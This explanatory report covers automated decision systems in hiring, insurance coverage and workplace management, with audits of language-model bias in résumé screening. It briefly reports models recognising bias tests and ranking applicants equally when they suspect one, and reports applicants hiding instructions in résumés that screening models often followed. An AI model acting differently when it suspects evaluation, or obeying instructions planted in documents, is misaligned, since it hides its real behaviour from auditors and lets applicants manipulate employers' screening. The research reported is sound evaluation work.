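# Automated decisions in hiring, health coverage and workplace control: how they work, whom they harm and how the law responds

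## How software came to decide on jobs, coverage and work

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people by producing a score, ranking, flag or recommendation. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, set work quotas, discipline staff and sometimes watch for union organizing. Health insurers use them to help decide whether to pay for treatment.

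Automated hiring systems grew out of applicant tracking software, which employers adopted over the past two decades to store and manage large numbers of applications. That software is now the main filter before any human review, according to *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026). Health insurers used decision trees to generate approvals long before the current interest in AI, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy organization KFF. Software that learns from past claims to predict the coverage decision is newer. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers, began mainly with platform work such as ride-hailing. It is spreading quickly through traditional sectors, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

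### From data to decision

In most of these systems, software gathers data about a person, turns the data into a score and compares the score with a threshold. A human may then sign off on the result, and the person receives a notice.

The hiring company pymetrics is unusually well documented because it opened its records to outside researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how its system works. An applicant plays 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which becomes "recommend" if it is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. The score measures how closely an applicant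 resembles the employer's current staff, which may or may not indicate how well that person would do the job.

The employer still formally decides, but the average position drew 2,404 applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because nobody could read them all. On average, 41.8 percent of applications received that result. Counting these as rejections is an inference, since the records contain recommendations, not employers' decisions, and some clients saw finer bands than yes or no.

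In this arrangement pymetrics is the vendor, which builds the software, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it on people. The vendor designs the games and the model, while the employer picks the 50 employees and decides what happens to people who score below the cutoff. One issue in the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday is whether a vendor can itself be held liable for discrimination. Among insurers the two roles overlap. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo for the association of state insurance regulators, reports that insurers developed 55 percent of their models in-house with outside components and only 10 percent purely in-house.

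The score can come from different kinds of software. Some software applies fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "reject anyone without a nursing licence" or "require the word 'payroll'". The results are predictable, but the rules are applied literally. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) describes how keyword matching treats a skill as missing when an applicant uses a different term for it. Other software makes statistical predictions by learning which features went with which outcomes in past cases, so it repeats any flaws in those cases. KFF cites algorithms that used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. They underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent because they had less access to care.

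A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, follows instructions written in ordinary words. A recruiter can ask it to rate an applicant's fit from 1 to 10 and explain why. It handles synonyms that a keyword rule misses. But its rating can change with the wording of the instruction or between two runs on the same résumé, and its explanation may not reflect what produced the rating. A single product may combine all these methods.

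Human sign-off varies just as much, since one reviewer may study the whole file and another may click through a queue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can make the second kind of review worth little. Notices also tend to give little information. Only 36 percent of insurers told Humphreys and fellow regulators that they inform consumers, beyond what credit-reporting law requires, about the data they collect for functions such as prior authorization and claims.

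### What moving a threshold does

An invented example shows how much depends on the cut-off. A hospital chain advertises for billing clerks and receives 1,000 applications, 500 each from ethnic groups A and B. Suppose 300 of the applicants could do the job well, though in real life nobody would know which ones.

| Cut-off | Applications left to read | Group A passing | Group B passing | Capable applicants refused |
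|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 760 | 400 | 360 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 300 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 340 | 200 | 140 | 140 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 means that staff read 210 fewer applications and that 65 more people who could have done the work are turned away. An applicant who scores 0.55 would probably have their application read under the old cut-off and be rejected under the new one, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

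The change also affects the two groups differently. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here it falls from 0.83 (50 percent over 60 percent) to 0.70 (28 over 40). Under the federal guidance that Bommasani and colleagues apply, a ratio below 0.8 signals a problem if the difference is also statistically significant, as it would be here. Failing this test, which lawyers call the four-fifths rule, triggers scrutiny but does not by itself prove a violation.

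US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Intentional discrimination is treating someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Disparate impact is when a neutral-looking practice excludes one protected group more than another, whatever the intent. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. The hospital chain in the example only wanted less to read, so any case against it would be for disparate impact.

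How a system treats cases that score below its threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. An insurer might approve every request that scores above 0.9 and send the rest to a nurse. Raising that threshold would delay some care without refusing any.

### What employers and insurers gain

In hiring, the pressure to automate comes from the number of applications. Recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Employ, a recruiting-software firm, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, HR Dive (2026) reported. At two minutes each, reading 291 applications takes almost ten hours. Some applications are now sent by software that applies on the applicant's behalf.

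Insurers have a different financial incentive, because they can keep what they don't spend on care. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run that coverage and pay for each member's care out of a fixed payment per member. If a day in a nursing home costs $500, ending a stay four days sooner saves the insurer $2,000, while the payment it receives stays the same. This incentive underlies the allegations in the lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will need post-acute care (nursing-home, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay). Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has also moved towards fixed payments. These payments made up 57.3 percent of its benefit spending in fiscal 2023, up from 23.5 percent in 2010, according to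 Becker's *Medicaid managed care is dominating* (2026).

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that a doctor or hospital get approval before giving a treatment. KFF distinguishes it from concurrent review, which takes place during care, and from claims review, which often takes place after care and determines whether and how much the insurer pays. Software can save money by making these reviews cheaper or by producing more denials, and a savings figure rarely shows which. For example, the insurer Sun Life reported more than $68 million in savings in 2025 for itself and its employer clients, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), but that figure combines savings from AI and digital health tools with those from other cost containment.

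Managers of hourly workers look at labour cost per unit of work. A packer who earns $20 an hour and fills 60 boxes an hour costs 33 cents a box. At 75 boxes an hour, the cost falls to 27 cents. Software that times every box lets a firm measure that difference and set a quota based on it.

Monitoring at work also affects the right to organize. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they form a union or act together over pay and conditions, and it forbids employers to interfere. It does not cover independent contractors, supervisors or farm workers. The privacy group EPIC and a workers' rights institute argue in *Who's Got the Power?* that employers use monitoring data to identify and deter organizers.

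### The case for automation

Supporters of automated prior authorization first point to its speed. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, acknowledges in its chapter *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that automation can speed up approvals and improve access to care. Insurers' trade groups told state regulators much the same in 2025 and asked for a common data format across all health plans, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025).

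The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Sixty percent thought algorithmic management tools had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. The paper adds that workers may benefit from more consistent treatment.

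People who make these decisions without software can also be biased. Experiments have repeatedly found that employers respond to racial signals in names on résumés, while pymetrics says it tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. Comparing software with biased people is fair, but the comparison is weaker when the software learns from those same people's decisions. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who studies insurers' use of AI, told KFF Health News (*As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*) that the tools could "replicate a bad human system", though her team also found benefits. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

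It is easier to believe that software speeds up decisions than that it improves them, because many organizations don't check the results. In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources staff, 56 percent of respondents said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded. In the figures Axios published, only 21 percent of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems did not screen out qualified people.

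### How widespread the systems are

Estimates of how many employers use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 percent of those asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Both figures include uses that have nothing to do with decisions about people.

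SHRM asked specifically about human resources and found that 39 percent of respondents' organizations used AI in that function, and 27 percent used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used it in human resources. SHRM drew the sample from its own panel and did not weight it.

Companies that sell résumé tools report far more. In MyPerfectResume's March 2026 survey, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73 percent of human-resources employees said they used AI in hiring decisions, and 65 percent said it rejected applicants before a person saw them. In another 2026 survey, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80 percent of hiring managers said they used AI, but only 6 percent said they let it advance or reject people with limited human review. Another 19 percent said AI screened out some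 candidates under rules that humans had set. A filter that automatically rejects applicants without a required licence may well count as an AI rejection in one survey and as a human decision in the other.

SHRM's 27 percent is probably the best estimate of how widely employers use what they call AI in recruiting. It likely misses older ranking software that employers don't call AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

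State regulators have better data on insurers, because they used their legal powers to examine companies. Sixteen states surveyed 93 insurers, and KFF reports that 84 percent of them used AI or machine learning for something, under a definition wide enough to include ordinary regression models. Of the 76 companies selling individual major medical plans, Humphreys counted 52 (68 percent) that reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and 9 that reported it for denying them. The 52 include companies only exploring the idea, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* puts the share of insurers already using AI in prior authorization at 37 percent, apparently from the same survey.

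The small number for denials may understate the influence of automation, because a tool that approves the easy requests also determines which ones reach a reviewer who may refuse them. In Medicaid, nearly all states and plans told MACPAC that automation does not make their final clinical decisions, but the commission also found that governments have limited ability to see what plans do.

Reported adoption is highest for algorithmic management. The OECD found that 90 percent of US firms use at least one tool, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. Its list of 15 uses ranges from scheduling shifts to punishing poor performance and includes software that only collects data. The countries differ more on narrower questions. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*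 (2025), a statement by the trade unions' body at the OECD, 55 percent of US firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6 percent in the European countries. For the European Union as a whole, EPRS lists estimates ranging from 14.5 percent of firms to 51.3 percent of workers.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The strongest sources on whether a particular system harmed particular people are records from the system in use and the findings of a court that has heard evidence. Experiments and official data come next, then leaked documents and surveys, and finally untested complaints. The order changes with the question. Surveys, for example, are poor evidence of harm but are often the only source on how common a practice is.

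Researchers rarely get records from live systems because the companies own them. The pymetrics researchers worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave the company no veto over their results. Outsiders more often run a paired-résumé audit, an experiment in which they submit applications that are identical except for a name or other group signal. A reliable difference in replies must come from that signal, so the method gives strong evidence of cause. But the experimenters cannot see whether a program or a person rejected an application, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

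Official data can cover a whole market and show, for instance, an insurer's overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. But their quality depends on what companies and agencies report. One state's Medicaid filing listed a $2,500 sanction but omitted $33.8 million in liquidated damages, according to Becker's.

A leaked document, if authentic, shows what a company planned or told its staff, but not whether the staff complied. Whoever leaked it also chose which pages to release.

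Lawsuits need the closest reading because a complaint, the filing that opens a case, shows only what one side alleges. A judge who declines to dismiss a case early on has generally assumed that the alleged facts are true and considered whether they would break the law. Any findings of fact come later, and many cases settle first. The US Labor Department, for example, accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the case ended in a settlement with a compensation fund. Patients' class actions over insurers' algorithms were still in court in May 2026, according to KFF.

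## How software ranks and rejects job applications

At a large employer, an application usually passes through several filters before anyone reads it. The applicant answers screening questions, a parser turns the résumé into structured data, a matching program compares that data with the job posting, and a ranking sets the order of the recruiter's list. Products differ in how many of these steps they include. A language model can now do the matching and ranking, or answer yes or no to each applicant.

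### From the application form to the shortlist

Applicants first answer knock-out questions, such as whether they may legally work in the country. The software rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer, without scoring the application. A discriminatory knock-out rule is fairly easy to recognize, but applicants rarely see the rules.

In a 2022 lawsuit, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Software can apply such age limits with a simple rule, without machine learning. The agency said the filter had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. According to the complaint, one woman discovered it when she reapplied with a later birth date but otherwise identical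 details and got an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on the facts.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a typical pipeline in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. In the parsing step, which is less visible, a language model rewrites each résumé as a short text with fixed fields: role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains. Anything the parser leaves out is missing from every later step. For example, if it skips the text box that contains a nurse's licence, the nurse will appear unlicensed.

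A second program, an embedding model, then turns each structured text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program does the same with the job posting and measures the angle between the two vectors by their cosine similarity:

s(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (|eᵢ| |eⱼ|)

Here eᵢ is the applicant's vector and eⱼ is the job's. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for payroll and one for spreadsheets. With a posting at (3, 4), an applicant at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An applicant at (0, 5), who knows spreadsheets but not payroll, would score 20/25 = 0.80. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for payroll alone, so it is hard to say why one applicant outscored another.

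Ranking sorts the applicants by that score. There is no pass mark, so the outcome depends on who else applies. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, someone with a score of 0.80 may rank high enough on Monday but too low by Friday, after 200 more people have applied.

A language model can replace the vectors, but its judgments then depend heavily on the form of the question. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing up to three qualifications at a time. They had four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judge the résumés in six formats. Removing three required qualifications lowered every model's scores out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no answers were much less sensitive. Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker résumé less often in only 2 of the 14 jobs. For a backend engineer, MiniMax-M3's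 average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version of the résumé.

Human experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés in only about 80 percent of comparisons, so a few of these misses may be defensible. Missing a required qualification is still a basic failure for a screener. Roy and colleagues also found that the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switches models but keeps its old cut-off will therefore change which applicants get through.

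### Where bias enters

Yashwant and colleagues recall the standard example of a model repeating the flaws in past hiring, a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers corrected for that word but had no guarantee that the model would not discriminate in another way. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows how a model can learn to discriminate but leaves open whether anyone lost a job because of it.

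That other route is usually a proxy, meaning information that correlates with a protected trait. Graduation year indicates age, and a postcode can indicate race. Employment gaps are more common among people who have cared for children or been seriously ill. In a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and Accenture, nearly half of the companies said they filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months. Such a rule can have a disparate impact based on sex or disability, even though it mentions neither.

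The job posting can introduce bias too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese company Recruit, tested this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They had six small open-weight models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. They varied the wording of the postings and kept the candidates identical except for their stated gender or race.

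| Wording of the posting | Candidate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative ("collaborative", "supportive") | Women | 7.53 |
| | Men | 7.11 |
| Assertive ("competitive", "decisive") | Women | 6.72 |
| | Men | 6.85 |
| Equal-opportunity language | Black | 8.45 |
| | White | 7.16 |
| "Cultural fit" and "polish" | Black | 6.25 |
| | White | 6.16 |

Women and Black candidates lost the most when the wording changed, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe these drops as penalties. But women ended up only 0.13 points below men on the assertive postings, and Black candidates still scored slightly above White ones on the "cultural fit" postings. Much of each drop was the loss of an advantage the group had under the other wording. The models were also small, and the prompt stated the candidate's race or gender, which a résumé seldom does. For employers, the important finding is that editing a posting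 can change which group the software favours.

### When only the name changes

Economists ran paired-résumé audits on employers long before anyone ran them on software. In the largest American one, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and assigned distinctively Black or White names at random. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

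Companies differed widely from the average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of employers. They built four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The researchers showed fourteen models one profile at a time and told them to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

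In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer, and the gap comes entirely from the pairs in which only one gets a yes. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should go each way. The actual split was 953 to 443. McNemar's test measures how far that is from an even split, and its statistic here is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186. A value above 10.8 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

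None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap.

| Model | Said yes to | Only White name got a yes | Only Black name got a yes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
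| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
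| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

The results for Gemini and Grok are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. The gender results followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

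Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points they attribute to the employers in the 2022 experiment. Kline and colleagues' own headline figure is 2.1 points, which makes the model about as biased as the average large employer. But the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so 2.1 points was 9 percent of the Black applicants' contact rate. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent, so its gap is small as a share of acceptances but large as a share of rejections. It rejected roughly 10 percent of Black-named applicants and 8 percent of White-named ones. A gap of that size would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

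The employers' figure may also partly reflect software that filtered some applications before a person saw them. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied little with the vendor running a company's hiring website, and concluded that screening algorithms probably did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

The claim that bias reversed between generations of models rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to improve models' behavior, overcorrected the bias, but they did not test this. Their prompt gave the company, job title, place and date of each posting but not the job description, so the models had little to judge an applicant against, and the study could not detect the effects of wording that Kitahara and Yamaguchi measured.

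GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 percent of the applicants, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 78 percent of the same group. In this experiment, an applicant's chances depended far more on which model the employer used than on the applicant's name.

### Why audits of language models disagree

A single model can favour one group on one question and another group on the next, and earlier work doesn't show a simple shift from old models that favoured White men to new ones that do the opposite. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from the GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 era on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. But most recommended lower pay for women, by under 3 cents on the dollar when all industries are combined.

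Averages can also hide opposite effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit by Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) using more than 360,000 résumés, in which models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Gao and colleagues' racial gap combines men and women, so opposite effects like these would partly cancel out.

The type of software matters too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite a 2024 audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of embedding models, which do the matching in the pipeline above. The models favored White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons. A reassuring result for a chatbot that answers yes or no is therefore weak evidence that a ranking built on vectors is unbiased.

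The newest large models show the smallest differences between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring decisions, shortlisting rates for Black-named and White-named applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

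Vohra and Ravikiran's most useful result is that an obvious bias test cannot reveal a model's preference even if one exists. When they showed a model four identical applications under four different names, it ranked them equal every time, and it did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew their ranking results from applications of varying quality and rotated the names among them so that no single request looked like a test.

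They also found an error in their own work. Rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications. Comparing similar applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

Two other studies found name effects in some models but not others. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to choose neither. Where awards or memberships revealed race and gender, models wrongly preferred a White man in 14 percent of cases and candidates from the other groups in 24 percent on average. When the models had to choose, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Roy and colleagues found significant score differences among American names in Nemotron-3-Ultra but not in the other three models they tested.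 For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

The direction of bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, contrasts the many findings of higher scores for women with one in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented language of job postings in male-dominated fields. On this evidence, a current frontier model asked a plain question about a résumé is unlikely to be strongly biased against Black or female names. Many models still show small biases, more often in favour of those groups than against them. An employer has to test its own system to know how it behaves.

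### Errors that fall on anyone

Treating names fairly is of limited use if the software cannot pick the better applicant. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models can do this by writing pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three additional relevant qualifications. When the difference was three qualifications, most models chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time. When it was one, GPT-5 chose correctly 83 to 90 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about half the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

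Most of the mistakes were refusals to choose between two résumés. A refusal is harmless if a person then reads both, but many products have to produce a ranking. On real résumés posted online, accuracy fell by a further 9 points on average.

The order in which résumés are presented can also decide the outcome. When Roy and colleagues showed two résumés together, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, found a small advantage for candidates listed first. The studies used different models and prompts, so a recruiter cannot correct for order with a general rule. Running each comparison in both orders would at least show whether order changed the result.

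Applicants' use of AI to write résumés can also distort how software ranks them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had seven language models write their own versions, and then used the same models as judges. With content quality held constant, most models favoured their own version over the human one, and the measured bias in the major models ranged from 67 to 82 percent.

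In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Instructing the screening model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. Because the hiring was simulated and the models date from the GPT-4o generation, the size of the effect today is uncertain, but the risk remains wherever applicants and employers use the same model.

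Some applicants hide instructions to the software in their résumés. Roy and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested frequently followed such instructions when the system did not mark the résumé as untrusted text. Warnings and markers reduced this, but one model still followed the instructions with both in place.

### Age and disability

Far fewer audits cover age and disability. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same age, and most name-based studies cannot test age. The best evidence on employers again comes from Kline and colleagues, who varied the high-school graduation date. A date that implied an age over 40 reduced the chance of contact by 0.6 percentage points, less than a third of the penalty for a Black name. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs, so it provides little evidence about experienced workers applying for senior ones.

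Yashwant and colleagues tested résumé-scoring software with 100 artificial candidates and five jobs, and included signals of older age and disability. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set, although some measures of ranking stability were borderline. No test résumé changed only age or only disability. One added both a disability and fluency in English, so an advantage from the fluency could have hidden a penalty for the disability. The parser also does not extract names or dates of birth, which may have removed part of the signal before scoring.

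In a 2024 study, Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington had GPT-4 rank a CV against the same CV with added disability-related achievements, such as a leadership award and a scholarship. GPT-4 was biased against the version with the added achievements. Giving it customized instructions about disability reduced the bias. The study was small and tested only one model, which is now old, but without newer audits there is no reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

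### From a bare model to a commercial product

Most of these experiments send a short instruction and a profile straight to a general-purpose model. A commercial product adds knock-out rules, a parser, the vendor's own instructions and a cut-off that the employer may adjust, and it may remove names before scoring. Gao and colleagues cite the lawsuit against Workday as a reason for their study, but they did not test Workday's software. Vohra and Ravikiran state that their results do not establish whether any deployed system is fair.

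The two résumés in a paired audit differ only in the name. They have the same graduation year, postcode and employment gaps, so the audit can detect a reaction to the name but not a rule that excludes more women because more women have gaps. Better access to products would not fix this, because finding that kind of disparate impact requires records of real applicants and what happened to them. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether a recruiter follows a biased recommendation.

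The same lack of records makes it hard to show that automated screening has given applicants opportunities they would otherwise have missed. The models that favoured Black or female names might accept people whom a biased recruiter would have rejected, but only by treating equally qualified applicants unequally. The evidence is clearer for software that applicants use themselves. Xu and colleagues cite work by Emma Wiles and others (2025) in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring.

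In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used past applications to a Fortune 500 company to build a screening algorithm. It gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, often because the company has hired few people like them. The algorithm selected a stronger and more diverse group of candidates for interview than the company's own process had. A conventional algorithm trained on the same company's data also improved hiring rates, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

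## Tests and interviews scored by software

After the résumé stage, employers often use a game-like test, a personality questionnaire or an interview. Many of these interviews no longer have a human interviewer. Instead, applicants record answers to questions on a screen. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that this format is replacing face-to-face interviews. Software may score the recordings. In the newest form, an AI voice agent interviews the applicant live.

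### From behaviour to a score

A game-like test records clicks, choices and reaction times. In one common game, players earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts, so the number of pumps serves as a measure of risk-taking. Pymetrics uses the client's current employees as its model of a good employee.

In a personality questionnaire, applicants rate statements about themselves, such as "I plan my week in advance" and "I make friends easily", or choose between them. The software adds up the answers into scores for traits such as conscientiousness, then compares the scores with a profile that the vendor or employer considers right for the job.

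HireVue, a large vendor of recorded interviews, uses a transcription service called Rev.ai to turn an applicant's speech into text and a language model based on Meta's RoBERTa to process the text, according to its *AI Readiness Guide*. The model represents each answer as a set of numbers. According to another HireVue document, a formula called a regression then weights these numbers to produce a score for each competency the job requires.

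In an undated FAQ, HireVue wrote that it compares candidates with top performers in the same position. HireVue's *The science behind AI scored* instead describes software that replicates how humans evaluate answers. These goals differ because human evaluators can be wrong about who will perform well.

Scores fall into a top, middle or low tier. Under the sample instructions in HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022), recruiters watch some lower-scoring interviews only if they have too few candidates. The hiring company may therefore reject applicants whose interviews nobody has watched.

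HireVue used to score faces too. The privacy group EPIC, in *In re HireVue*, cited the company's statement that facial expressions determined 10 to 30 percent of a score. Maurer's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (2021) reports that the company stopped this in March 2020, after its own research found that language analysis had become more predictive.

A live AI interviewer combines three systems, which Jabarian and Henkel describe in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a language model composes the next question, and a speech generator reads it aloud. The interview produces a recording and a transcript, which software or a person can score.

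### Whether the score predicts job performance

A hiring test has validity if its scores predict how well people do the job. This is usually measured by the correlation between scores and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of studies and estimated the correlation for structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same job-related questions, at about 0.42, the highest of the common selection methods. At that correlation, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of people with above-average scores will be above-average performers, compared with 50 percent for a useless test.

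Reliability means consistency: a reliable test gives the same person a similar score on two occasions. It limits how high validity can go:

validity ≤ √(reliability of the score × reliability of the performance measure)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, validity can be at most √0.54, or about 0.73. It can also be zero, even if a test is highly reliable. An employer could measure bookkeepers' height and get the same result every time, but the result wouldn't show how well they keep books.

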